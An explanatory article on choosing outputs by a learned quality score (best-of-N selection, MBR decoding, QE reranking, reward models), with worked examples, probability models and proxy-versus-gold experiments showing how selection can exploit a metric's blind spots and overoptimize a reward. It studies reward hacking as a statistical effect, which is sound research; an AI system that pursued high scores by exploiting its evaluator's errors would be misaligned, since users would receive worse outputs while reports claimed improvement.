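# Choosing outputs by a learned quality score: when selection exploits the score's errors, and what reduces the risk

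## How a learned score picks an output

A translation system or chatbot can produce many different outputs for the same input. In best-of-N selection, the system generates N candidates, a second model gives each one a quality score, and the user receives only the one that scores best. The second model has learned to estimate quality from human judgements, so nobody has to read the candidates or supply a correct answer to compare them with. In machine translation, the second model is usually a quality-estimation (QE) metric, and researchers also call the procedure QE reranking. For chatbots, the second model is a reward model.

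However, the score is only an estimate of quality. Taking the highest of many scores favours good candidates, but it also favours candidates whose scores are too high, and nothing in the procedure separates the two. Most of the direct evidence on how much this matters comes from translation, because professional translators can compare the chosen output with the source and count its mistakes.

Text generators write one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token at each step. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token each time and yields one output. Sampling draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, so repeated runs yield different outputs, which form the candidate pool. Selecting from this pool can improve on the generator's first answer because high probability is a poor guide to quality. *Quality-Aware Decoding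 for Neural Machine Translation* (2022) recounts that the single most probable output of a neural translation model was often the empty string. The pool may contain a better translation, but the system needs a way to identify it.

### Where the score comes from

*CometKiwi* (Rei, Treviso and colleagues, 2022) describes a QE metric that researchers were still using for selection in late 2026. Its input is the source sentence and the translation, joined into one sequence. A multilingual language model converts each token in the sequence into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token in its context. The metric combines the vectors from the model's different layers, takes the one that represents the whole sequence, and passes it through a small network that outputs a single number.

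The metric learns to estimate quality from human ratings. Rei and colleagues first trained it on 657,000 translations in 24 language pairs, each with a human rating from earlier translation competitions, and then on further ratings, some of them from professional error annotation. For whole sentences, training reduces the squared difference between the metric's score and the human rating. In their tests, the rank correlation between the strongest version's scores and human ratings varied by language pair, from 0.38 for English–Japanese to 0.87 for Romanian–English, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

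A reference-based metric also takes a reference as input, which is a translation that counts as correct. *COMET* (2020), the ancestor of CometKiwi, combines the source, the translation and the reference. The QE version leaves out the reference, as *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (2024) explains. References are practical for a fixed test set, where someone can pay for them once. A new sentence from a customer has no reference, so a reference-based metric can't score its translations. Evaluators keep using references partly because they tend to make scores for single segments more reliable.

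The oldest metrics that recur in this research are the overlap metrics BLEU and chrF, which count the sequences of words or characters that a translation shares with the reference. They are not learned, and they can give a correct paraphrase a low score. BLEURT is a learned, reference-based metric trained on human ratings. *xCOMET* (2023) introduced a relative of COMET that scores a sentence and marks its probable errors, with a severity for each.

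MetricX, from Google, is another learned family. Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025), in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, built its 2025 version on Gemma 3, an open language model with 12 billion parameters, and trained it to work with or without a reference. Their training data include a small share of artificial bad translations, such as fluent sentences unrelated to the source, because real rated translations contain too few of them. A metric learns about errors from examples, and an error that is rare in the examples is a natural candidate for a blind spot, a kind of mistake that the metric fails to penalise. (MetricX predicts a penalty, so its best score is the lowest one. "Highest-scoring" means "best-scoring" throughout this field, whichever way a particular scale runs.)

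The newest family consists of general language models prompted to judge a translation. *Pterodactyl* (Garland and Berger, 2026) describes such judges, used without references, as increasingly common in recent competitions. *Hy-MT3* (2026) uses a prompt with a written rubric, with or without a reference, while *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) describes a translation system whose judges compare candidates two at a time. For its 2026 scoring competition, the Conference on Machine Translation, WMT (2026), still planned to run the older metrics BLEU, chrF and COMET-22 as baselines beside GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash.

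For chatbot answers there is rarely anything like a source text to check against, and people find it easier to say which of two answers they prefer than to put a number on one. Reward models therefore usually learn from pairs. As *RewardBench 2* (2025) lays out, each training example contains a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer, and the model learns to give every answer a number r such that

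P(answer 1 preferred to answer 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

Two answers with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred, and an answer whose reward is higher by 1 has about a 73% chance of being preferred. The prediction depends only on the difference between the rewards, so a reward of 3.2 has no meaning by itself, whereas a QE score is meant to match a human rating scale. Selection uses both in the same way. The program computes a number from the input and each output, then keeps the output with the best number.

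### Two selection rules applied to one sentence

Take an invented example. The source is the German sentence *Der Laden öffnet erst um zehn*, which means that the shop does not open before ten o'clock. The small word *erst* ("not until") is the trap. A translation system samples four candidates:

- A: The shop doesn't open until ten.
- B: The shop only opens at ten.
- C: The store opens only at ten.
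- D: The shop is open until ten.

The first three are correct, though C is a little stiff. D is perfectly good English and tells the customer the wrong thing.

*Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (Tan, Mitani and colleagues, 2025) describes best-of-N selection in three steps: generate N candidates y₁ to y_N for the source x, compute a QE score Q(x, yᵢ) for each, and keep the candidate with the highest score. The metric scores each candidate independently. Suppose it gives too much credit for fluency and too little weight to *erst*, and scores A 0.86, B 0.84, C 0.79 and D 0.88. The program then keeps D.

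Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding scores each candidate in the same pool against the others, using a metric that compares a translation with a reference. The other candidates stand in for the reference and are called pseudo-references. To score A, the program treats B, C and D in turn as the correct translation and averages the three results. It repeats this for every candidate and keeps the one with the highest average. The middle columns of the table show invented scores against each pseudo-reference.

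| Candidate | QE score | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against D | MBR average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: doesn't open until ten | 0.86 | – | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| B: only opens at ten | 0.84 | 0.86 | – | 0.90 | 0.61 | **0.79** |
| C: opens only at ten | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.90 | – | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| D: is open until ten | **0.88** | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.56 | – | 0.61 |

MBR decoding keeps B. D comes last because it resembles the other candidates least. *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation* (2021) quotes an older description of the winner as a consensus translation, the one "closest on average to all likely translations". The name "minimum Bayes risk" comes from statistics, where risk means expected loss. *It's MBR All the Way Down* (2023) gives the general form, in which minimising expected loss is the same as maximising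 expected similarity.

Neither rule needs a human reference when choosing an output. Best-of-N selection relies entirely on the QE metric's ability to compare a translation with its source. MBR decoding relies on its comparison metric and also on the generator being right more often than wrong, or at least on its wrong answers differing from one another. If three of the four samples had been variants of the mistranslation "the shop is open until ten", MBR decoding would have picked one of them and ranked the only correct translation last. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, suspect that in real systems a fluent invention that recurs across many pseudo-references will similarly score well, especially if the metric ignores the source.

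MBR decoding also takes more computation than best-of-N selection, because it computes roughly N² scores instead of N. This is trivial for four candidates, but *When is more search useful?* (Garcia Gilabert, Sennrich and Martins, 2026) sampled 1,024 per sentence, which would require about a million comparisons for full MBR decoding. Some researchers therefore combine the two methods, using a QE metric to discard most of the pool and MBR decoding to choose among the rest.

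### How people grade the result

Testing whether selection helps or hurts requires a measure of quality other than the selecting metric, which is the metric used to choose among the candidates. In translation, this measure is usually human ratings collected under one of two protocols.

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) scores a translation by adding up penalties for its errors. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) established the version that most translation research follows. Professional translators read each segment in the context of its document, mark the errors, and label each with a category and a severity. A major error adds 5 points to the penalty, a minor one 1 point, and a minor punctuation error 0.1. A segment too garbled to mark individual errors gets 25. Raters mark at most five errors per segment, so scores run from 0 (perfect) to 25. Candidate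 D above would probably get one major error for its reversed meaning, and A and B none. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it gave the best balance between stable rankings and the ability to tell systems apart.

Error Span Annotation (ESA) is cheaper than MQM. In the protocol, described in *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024), raters mark major and minor errors without sorting them into categories, then score the whole segment from 0 to 100 (best). In one example, a system translated "I've entered the burrata dimension" using the German verb for entering data into a form, and the rater gave the translation 70. Marking the errors first is meant to make the final score more consistent. ESA ranked translation systems about as well as a fresh round of MQM did, without requiring MQM experts.

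Human ratings are also noisy. When Kocmi and colleagues had a new group of experienced raters repeat an MQM campaign on some of the same English–German translations, the new group marked 0.53 errors per segment, compared with 3.37 for the original raters. MQM scores from different studies are therefore hard to compare. Comparisons are most trustworthy when the same person rates both the selected and unselected translations of a sentence, as in the study by Kovacs and colleagues.

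### Worse than before, or better by less than promised

People often treat two failures of selection as one. The chosen output may be worse than what the user would have received without selection, or it may be better, but by less than one would expect from the rise in score.

Kovacs and colleagues give an example of the first. A Chinese customer reports that the seller said on the phone that the item had not shipped yet and could go out in the afternoon. Greedy decoding gave "The seller said not yet, and it will be shipped in the afternoon", which received a 1-point MQM penalty for awkwardness. MBR decoding, with either MetricX or xCOMET, chose a version in which the seller does not have the item in stock. It reads smoothly, but the rater gave it a 10-point penalty for accuracy and 1 more for fluency. QE reranking with a CometKiwi model chose an error-free translation from the same pool.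 QE reranking therefore did better than MBR decoding here, the opposite of what the invented shop sentence might suggest.

A single sentence is weak evidence, and the first failure matters for a decision only if it occurs on average across sentences. If it does, the right response is to turn off selection or change the metric.

In the second failure, selection improves the output, but by less than the score predicts. Suppose that among unselected translations, a difference of 0.07 in QE score goes along with a difference of two MQM points. Selection then raises the average QE score by 0.07, and raters find an improvement of only one point. Users are still better off, but a company that weighed the cost of 100 extra samples against the predicted two points has overpaid. The remedy is to keep selecting by the score and either discount it or stop reporting it as evidence of improvement.

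In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) treat the gap between predicted and actual reward as a sign of how far selection has exploited the reward model, and they note that the gap can widen while actual reward is still rising. Over-optimisation in the stricter sense begins when actual quality stalls or falls while the score keeps rising. Even then, quality can be well above where it started, so a decline does not prove that users would do better without selection.

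The measured gain from selection depends on what the selected output is compared with. Tan and colleagues compare the best of 1,024 candidates with one random sample from the same model, while Kovacs and colleagues compare selected translations with greedy decoding. Greedy decoding is probably harder to beat, because a single random sample is on average no better than the greedy output and often worse. Part of any gain over a random sample may therefore only make up for the randomness of sampling, so a positive result against a random sample and a neutral one against greedy decoding need not conflict.

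### The generator stays fixed

Developers can also use a quality score to train the generator. In reinforcement learning, the generator produces outputs and receives scores for them, and training adjusts its weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The cycle then repeats with the adjusted model. Over many rounds, the generator can drift toward outputs that the original model would almost never have produced. If the score has a flaw, training can steadily push the generator toward outputs that exploit it.

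Best-of-N selection leaves the generator's weights unchanged and picks from outputs the generator has already produced, so it can exploit only the scoring errors that occur in that pool. This limits the damage, because selecting from N samples makes any particular output at most N times as likely as it was before. If the metric would wrongly give some bizarre text the top score, but the generator produces that text only once in 100,000 samples, a pool of 100 will contain it for about one input in a thousand.

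That limit offers little protection against common errors. If a mistranslation appears in one sample out of twenty, a pool of 100 will contain it more than 99% of the time. If the metric overrates it, selection will return it almost every time, whereas an unselected sample would contain it 5% of the time. This is why *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment of the field, warns that a larger N may make outputs that exploit the reward model easier to find. Gao and colleagues also found that, at the same reward-model score, the gap between predicted and actual reward was broadly similar for selection and reinforcement learning. So selection's advantage seems to come mostly from the limit on how far it can raise the score, and less from any immunity to the score's errors.

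Another practical advantage of this method is that a researcher who keeps the whole pool of candidates can choose again with a different metric or a smaller N, and ask raters whether the second choice is better than the first.

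## What the mathematics of selection predicts

Probability theory can predict how much of a winning score is real quality and how much is luck, given an assumption about how the metric's errors behave. Depending on that assumption, a larger pool may always help, or it may eventually give worse results than no selection.

### Errors that follow a bell curve

We model a candidate's score as S = Q + E, where Q is its true quality, as a careful rater would judge it, and E is the metric's error. We assume that Q and E are independent and that each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero, so a candidate with zero quality is average for that sentence. The standard deviations σ_Q and σ_E measure how widely quality and error vary from candidate to candidate.

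The score is then normal too, with standard deviation √(σ_Q² + σ_E²). Let m(N) be the expected largest value among N draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.77 for 16 and 2.59 for 128. The winner's expected score is

m(N) × √(σ_Q² + σ_E²).

To get from the winner's score to its quality, Gao and colleagues use a standard property of normal variables. On average, a fraction σ_Q² / (σ_Q² + σ_E²) of a candidate's score advantage is real quality, and the rest is error. Multiplying the two expressions gives the winner's expected quality:

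m(N) × σ_Q² / √(σ_Q² + σ_E²).

If quality and error both have a standard deviation of 1, half of the winner's advantage in score is, on average, an advantage in quality. At N = 16 the expected score is 2.50 and the expected quality is 1.25. At N = 128 they are 3.67 and 1.83, so eight times as many candidates add less than 0.6 units of quality. If the metric had twice the error (σ_E = 2), the expected quality at N = 16 would still be 0.79, but the expected score would be 3.95.

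So when the score's errors are independent and normal, selected outputs fall short of their scores, but selection never does harm. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this shortfall to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is usually someone who overestimated what the item was worth. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, true quality eventually fell while the score rose, so they conclude that independent normal noise can't fully explain their results.

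### A rare error that the metric likes

The same model can also include a blind spot. Each candidate then has a 1% chance of containing an error that the metric rewards so strongly that the candidate outscores every clean one. The error lowers quality by 5 units, which is large compared with the ordinary standard deviation of 1. An example could be an error like the shop that is "open until ten".

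The chance that a pool contains at least one such candidate is 1 − 0.99^N, which is 15% at N = 16 and 72% at N = 128. If the pool has none, selection works as before. If it has one, that candidate wins, and its expected quality is −5, because it won through its error and is otherwise an average candidate. With p for the chance of at least one flawed candidate and σ_Q = σ_E = 1, the winner's expected quality is

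(1 − p) × m(N)/√2 − 5p.

The last column of the table belongs to a second metric that catches nine in ten of these errors.

| Candidates | Chance of a flawed one | Quality, no blind spot | Quality, 1% blind spot | Quality, second metric added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4% | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 8% | 1.01 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| 16 | 15% | 1.25 | 0.32 | 1.15 |
| 32 | 28% | 1.46 | −0.31 | 1.26 |
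| 128 | 72% | 1.83 | −3.11 | 1.01 |
| 1,024 | over 99.9% | 2.30 | −5.00 | −2.38 |

With one metric, quality peaks at six or seven candidates. By about 25, selection is no better than taking one candidate at random, which gives an average quality of −0.05. The selecting metric's score keeps rising as candidates are added, so the decline in quality can't be seen from that score alone.

The calculation assumes that flawed candidates always win, that the program picks at random if there are several, and that candidates are independent of one another. It also assumes that every sentence carries the same 1% risk, which is probably the least realistic assumption, because a trap like *erst* is present in only some sentences. Suppose instead that one sentence in ten has a trap, and that a tenth of its candidates fall into it. The overall rate is still 1%, but average quality is now 0.74 at N = 16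 and 1.15 at N = 128. The average no longer collapses, because nine sentences in ten are safe at any N. For the remaining tenth, selection from 128 candidates returns the mistranslation almost every time, so an improvement in average quality does not rule out consistent failure on some sentences.

The damage also depends on flawed candidates scoring higher than good ones. Programmers often resample a program until one version passes a set of tests, and a wrong program that passes then scores only the same as a correct one. If 30% of samples are correct and 10% are wrong but pass, then 75% of accepted programs are correct, however many attempts the programmer allows. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed that such false positives limit accuracy no matter how much computation is used. On two coding benchmarks whose tests cover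 only part of what a program should do, weaker models also had higher false-positive rates. When wrong programs were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

### What a second metric adds

Suppose a second metric screens the pool first and has a 90% chance of removing each candidate that contains the error, independently of the others. The rate of undetected errors falls from 1% to 0.1%. As the last column of the table shows, the best pool size rises from six or seven to about 40, and the point at which selection stops helping moves from about 25 candidates to about 350. At 1,024 candidates, the average is again far below zero. Cutting the error rate tenfold therefore makes the best pool only about six times as large, although it raises the break-even point about fourteenfold.

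If the second metric has the same blind spot, it removes none of these candidates, and the results are the same as with one metric. If the program instead averages the two scores, and the metrics' ordinary errors are independent, the variance of the ordinary error halves. On pools without flawed candidates, the gain at N = 16 then rises from 1.25 to 1.44. But flawed candidates still outscore all others, so overall quality is 0.49 at N = 16 and −3.03 at N = 128, compared with 0.32 and −3.11 with one metric. A developer who tested the pair on small pools would see an improvement and might conclude that larger pools were now safe.

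The important quantity is how often the two metrics are wrong about the same candidates, which cannot be worked out from their separate accuracies. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), which studies how to allocate computation when the verifier is imperfect, includes the correlation between repeated verifier calls in its model. Two metrics that share training data or an underlying language model probably share more errors than two unrelated metrics, but how many more has to be measured.

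### How often very large errors occur

The blind spot in these calculations is a crude way to model extreme errors that are more common than under a bell curve. A more general approach is to examine the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly large errors become rarer as their size increases.

To reach a given high score, a candidate with quality 1 needs an error one unit smaller than a candidate with quality 0 does. How much this helps depends on the tail of the error distribution. For three textbook error distributions in their standard form, the table shows how many times more likely the better candidate is to get the given score.

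| Distribution of errors | At a score of 5 | At a score of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 90 | about 300 million |
| Laplace (a sharper peak, tails that shrink exponentially) | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Student's t with 3 degrees of freedom (heavy tails) | 2.2 | 1.2 |

If the score's errors are normally distributed, the evidence of quality gets stronger as the score rises. If they follow a Laplace distribution, the strength of the evidence stays constant. If they follow a t-distribution, huge errors are common enough that an error one unit larger is almost as likely, so an extreme score carries almost no information about quality.

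Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, modelled a system that accepts any output scoring above a threshold, as the threshold rises without limit. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. They assumed that quality and error are independent. They proved that if the error is heavy-tailed (roughly, its tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential) and the tail of quality is sufficiently lighter, the expected quality of accepted outputs approaches that of unselected ones, even though the accepted scores rise without limit. If the tail of the error shrinks faster than any exponential and quality has no upper limit, expected quality rises without limit.

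*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analyzes best-of-N selection when quality is bounded, as it is on human rating scales. If the score's errors are normally distributed, the winner's quality approaches the best the generator can produce as N grows. Under Laplace errors, it levels off somewhere between the average and the best. Under heavy-tailed errors, it returns to the average, so if selection helped at some smaller N, there is a best N beyond which more candidates lower the winner's quality.

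Their simulations, with pools of up to 512 candidates, also show how easily a test can miss this decline. When the errors were t-distributed with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, quality rose and then fell, whether the score tracked quality closely or loosely. With 30 degrees of freedom, where the distribution is nearly normal, quality was still rising at 512 candidates, although the theorem implies that it eventually falls. Gui and colleagues prove more generally that a defect confined to the top fraction δ of scores has almost no effect until N approaches 1/δ. Good results with 30 candidates therefore don't establish that the metric is reliable for the top 0.1% of scores.

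### When bad outputs get the noisiest scores

Apart from the blind spot, everything so far assumes that the metric's error is unrelated to translation quality. That assumption is doubtful, because a metric trained mostly on competent translations could well be more erratic on bad ones.

Even normally distributed errors can do damage if their standard deviation varies with quality. Gui and colleagues show that, in this case, the winner's quality converges to the level at which the errors are most variable as the number of candidates, N, grows. If the errors are most variable for the worst outputs, selection eventually does worse than choosing at random. In four of the six simulated settings where the noise grew as quality fell, the winner's quality began to fall by the time N reached 512. In one of those four, the score's rank accuracy, which measures how well it orders candidates overall,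 was still 0.83.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, reach a similar result for answers that are simply right or wrong. Best-of-N selection succeeds when the highest-scoring correct answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose that scores are normal within each group, with means μ_c for correct and μ_w for wrong answers, and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. The difference in means dominates in small pools, and the difference in spread dominates in large ones. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, accuracy first rises and then falls, eventually to zero. The best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

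N* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) ).

This is a rough crossover point, not the exact optimum, and it is very sensitive to the spreads. With a difference in means of 1 and standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, N* is about 7. If the larger standard deviation is 1.25 instead, N* is about 3,000. Nobody is likely to know the spread of a real metric's scores on wrong outputs precisely enough to tell these two cases apart in advance.

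Selection can also fail when the metric is right on average. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the error averages zero at every level of quality. The metric is noisy for outputs within one standard deviation of average quality and exact for all others. Extreme scores then come almost entirely from middling outputs with large positive errors, so the quality of the selected outputs returns to the average, even though the errors have light tails.

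For the same reason, a low average error gives little protection. Suppose that one output in a thousand gets a score 10 units too high and all other scores are exact. The mean squared error is only 0.1, but a pool of 1,000 has a 63% chance of containing such an output. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove that, for a reward model with a known mean squared error, a well-chosen N can give the best achievable result if the generator produces good answers often enough, but performance degrades once N passes a critical size. The mean squared error does limit the worst case. Selection makes any output at most N times as likely, so the mean squared error among selected outputs is at most N times the original. The typical error therefore grows by at most a factor of √N, which is 4 for 16 candidates and about 11 for 128.

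In best-of-N selection, the curve of quality against N can change direction more than once. Gui and colleagues prove that it has no more turning points than the curve of average quality against score rank, which may itself turn several times. Khalaf and colleagues state that the curve turns at most once for any bounded measure of quality, but this is too strong as a general claim. If quality dips at N = 20, it may still recover at N = 200, and the recovery may not last.

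### How far selection moves the outputs

Researchers often measure the strength of selection by how much it changes the distribution of outputs, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the logarithm of the ratio of an output's probability under selection to its original probability, averaged over the outputs that selection returns. It is zero when selection leaves the distribution unchanged.

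For best-of-N selection there is a simple formula. Let u be the fraction of the generator's outputs that score below a given output. If no two outputs tie, selection makes an output at rank u more likely by a factor of N·u^(N−1). The average of log u among the winners is −1/N, so the divergence comes to

log N − (N − 1)/N,

with natural logarithms. This is 1.84 for 16 candidates, 3.86 for 128 and 5.93 for 1,024. Gao and colleagues used the formula to place best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning on a common scale.

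Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, showed that the formula is only an upper bound on the divergence. In their example, a generator has two possible outputs, each with probability one half, and the score prefers one of them. Best-of-N selection returns the preferred output with probability 1 − 1/2^N, so the true divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69, while the formula's value grows without limit as N increases. The formula is nearly exact when the pool is unlikely to contain the same output twice, as with long chatbot answers. When a translation system renders a short sentence the same way in a third of its samples, the case is closer to the two-output example, and the formula overstates how much selecting from 128 samples changes the output distribution.

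Beirami and colleagues also bound the win rate. The best of N outputs beats a fresh sample from the generator, on the score used for selection, at most N/(N + 1) of the time, or 94% for N = 16.

A small divergence is weak evidence that selection is safe, though it is sometimes taken as a sign of safety. The formula depends only on N, the number of candidates, so it gives 3.86 for 128 candidates whether the metric has no blind spot and quality rises by 1.83, or has the 1% blind spot and quality falls by 3.11. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) also points out that even a slowly growing logarithm has no upper limit.

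Selection avoids one extreme failure that training can produce. Kwa and colleagues prove that when a reward is heavy-tailed, a trained model can reach an arbitrarily high score while barely diverging from the original model, by very rarely producing outputs that the reward enormously overrates. Selection can only choose from N samples from the original model. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that, for a broad family of heavy-tailed rewards, this limits the reachable score to the order of a power of log N. The quality of the selected output may still fall back to the average.

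### An analysis in which errors disappear

Farinhas, Li and Martins (2024) reach a much more optimistic conclusion in *Reranking Laws for Language Generation*. They compare selection to sending a message several times over a noisy line and prove that an imperfect reranker can drive the rate of unacceptable outputs to zero as N grows.

Their outputs are either acceptable or unacceptable, and each candidate is unacceptable with probability ε. A perfect reranker fails only if all N candidates are unacceptable, which has probability ε^N if they are independent. A random one fails with probability ε. For the cases in between, Farinhas and colleagues use the Mallows model, a standard description of noisy rankings. It starts from the true order of the candidates and makes any other order less likely the more swaps of neighbours it takes to get there. The reranker then picks the truly best candidate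 most often, and each step down the true order multiplies the chance of being picked by a constant q between 0 and 1. The failure rate works out as

( [q(1 − ε) + ε]^N − q^N ) / (1 − q^N).

With ε = 0.3 and q = 0.5, the reranker picks the best candidate from a large pool only half the time. The failure rate falls from 30% with one candidate to 12% with four, 3% with eight and 0.1% with 16. In the blind-spot model, by contrast, a pool of 16 was already larger than the best size.

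The two models differ on what happens to a bad candidate when good ones join the pool. Farinhas and colleagues assume that every unacceptable output ranks below every acceptable one in the true order. Each new acceptable candidate therefore pushes the bad ones one place further down and, in the Mallows model, multiplies their chance of being picked by roughly q. To put the worst of 16 candidates on top, the reranker would have to make 15 swaps in the wrong direction, which is extremely improbable under that model. If a metric has a blind spot, however, a single scoring error can put a bad candidate on top, no matter how many good ones are in the pool.

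The result also holds for a weaker reranker, whose chance of picking a candidate falls only as a power of its true rank. It requires that the few truly best candidates keep a substantial share of the picks however large the pool becomes. A reranker can beat chance without meeting this requirement, as Farinhas and colleagues show with one whose chance of picking a candidate falls linearly from the best to the worst. As the pool grows, the failure rate drops from ε to about ε² and levels off, so with ε = 0.3 it never gets below about 9%.

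Farinhas and colleagues also drop the assumption that candidates are independent, since samples from one model tend to fail together on hard inputs. Adding candidates then reduces failures more slowly, even with a perfect reranker. They fitted their mathematical model to translations of English medical text into Portuguese, Spanish and Russian, with 50 samples per sentence. In the fitted curve for a perfect reranker, failures eventually shrink in proportion to N^−0.46, where N is the number of candidates, so ten times as many candidates cut failures by a factor of about three.

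The fit to real translations was reasonable, but it can't show which picture is right. Human ratings of every candidate were too expensive, so Farinhas and colleagues counted a translation as unacceptable if the reference-based metric COMET-22 scored it below 0.85. They selected translations either with CometKiwi, which comes from the same family of metrics, or by MBR decoding with COMET-22 itself. A translation whose only error goes undetected by the whole family would therefore count as acceptable. The experiment shows that CometKiwi rarely promotes translations that COMET-22 scores poorly, but it provides little evidence about errors that neither metric penalizes.

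### The shape of real errors

The theory describes the risk in terms of three measurable quantities, but doesn't determine their values: how often the generator produces an error that the metric overrates, where the metric ranks that error, and how much the error harms the user.

Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 outputs of a small chat model with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha and found that the scores were roughly normally distributed, with no sign of heavy tails. This is mildly reassuring, although they measured only the scores and had to infer the errors. They also doubt that error and quality are independent in practice, and suggest that dependence between the two is the most likely reason Gao and colleagues saw quality fall.

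Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 answers, labelled correct or incorrect, for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem and a generator in mathematics and programming. Correct answers had higher average scores, but in many settings the scores of wrong answers varied more. If the scores are close to normally distributed, this combination makes accuracy rise and then fall as selection becomes stricter. Gui and colleagues compared 13 reward models on five tasks. The answers in the top eighth of scores were worse than average in only six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all involving writing code. However, they had only 32 answers per prompt, so they could not measure what happens at the top one in a thousand.

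Scores are very easy to collect, and *Best-of-Tails* (2026) uses the shape of their upper tail to decide how cautiously to select. But a long upper tail may consist of excellent outputs or overrated ones, which can't be distinguished by their scores alone. Gui and colleagues used the spread of the top scores to predict where a smaller pool would help, and their predictions were worse than chance. The measured quality of the top-ranked outputs predicted this very well, as did ordinary rank accuracy, but both measures require knowing which outputs are good.

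In mathematics and programming, an answer key or a test suite provides that knowledge with little effort. Translation requires human raters, who would have to rate about 3,000 randomly chosen candidates to have a 95% chance of seeing even one example of an error that occurs in one candidate per thousand. Rating the candidates that the metric ranks highest is far more efficient, because overrated errors are concentrated among them.

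## Experiments with a stand-in for the truth

Researchers don't need human raters to test how a real score behaves on the outputs it rates highest. They can use a gold evaluator, either an answer key or a large reward model, as a stand-in for the truth.

When the stand-in is a large reward model, called the gold model, it compares pairs of answers, and its choices replace human preferences. A weaker reward model, called the proxy, learns to imitate those choices. For each new prompt, the generator samples many answers, both models score every answer, and a program selects by the proxy's score alone. The gold scores then show whether the selected answers are any better. When the stand-in is an answer key, the program only has to check whether the selected answer is correct.

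One large pool of answers gives the result for every smaller N. The K answers in the pool are first sorted from worst to best by proxy score. If N of them are then drawn at random, the answer at rank i is selected when it is drawn and the other N − 1 all rank below it. This has probability C(i − 1, N − 1) / C(K, N), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. In a pool of four with N = 2, the probabilities from worst to best are 0, 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. Averaging the gold scores with these weights gives the expected quality of best-of-2 selection, and repeating the calculation for other values of N gives the rest of the curve. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) traced such curves up to N = 12,500 for 1,000 prompts in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. Generating and scoring those 12.5 million answers took about 700 hours on a single A100 graphics processor.

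### A formula for the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues introduced this design at OpenAI in 2022. Their gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and the main generator had 1.2 billion. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers kept 10% of the pairs for validation. It always labelled the higher-scoring answer as better, so the training labels had none of the random disagreement that human raters produce.

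As N grew, the gold score rose and then fell. The researchers fitted the gain over unselected answers with

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, log N − (N − 1)/N. The coefficient α is the slope at the start, when selection is weak. The coefficient β determines how quickly the curve bends downward. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β), and returns to zero at twice that d.

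The two terms correspond to the two kinds of error in the theory. If errors are independent and normal, expected quality is proportional to m(N), the expected largest of N standard normal draws. For pools of 16 to 1,024 candidates, m(N) is about 1.3d, so the bell-curve model predicts an almost straight line in d. Ordinary noise makes that line less steep, and the βd² term measures the departure from it. Gao and colleagues attribute most of β to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy may have learned that longer answers are better and still give them higher scores when the extra length no longer helps.

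The formula also shows how gradual the decline can be. Suppose, for example, that the gain peaks at N = 100.

| Candidates | KL divergence | Share of the peak gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 86% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 92% |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 74% |
| about 5 million | 14.5 | 0% |

A developer who used ten times too many candidates would lose only 8% of the gain but waste a much larger share of the computation. The loss is larger when the gain peaks early. If it peaked at N = 10, using 100 candidates would keep only 63% of the peak gain, and using about 740 would keep none. Even so, the gain falls much more slowly than in the blind-spot model of the previous section.

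The researchers chose the formula when they had data only up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the gold scores well in an experiment up to N = 60,000. This is good evidence for the shape of the curve in this setting, but the experiment did not test pools of millions. The formula describes an average over many prompts. For a single prompt, the gold score of the selected answer can fall and rise several times.

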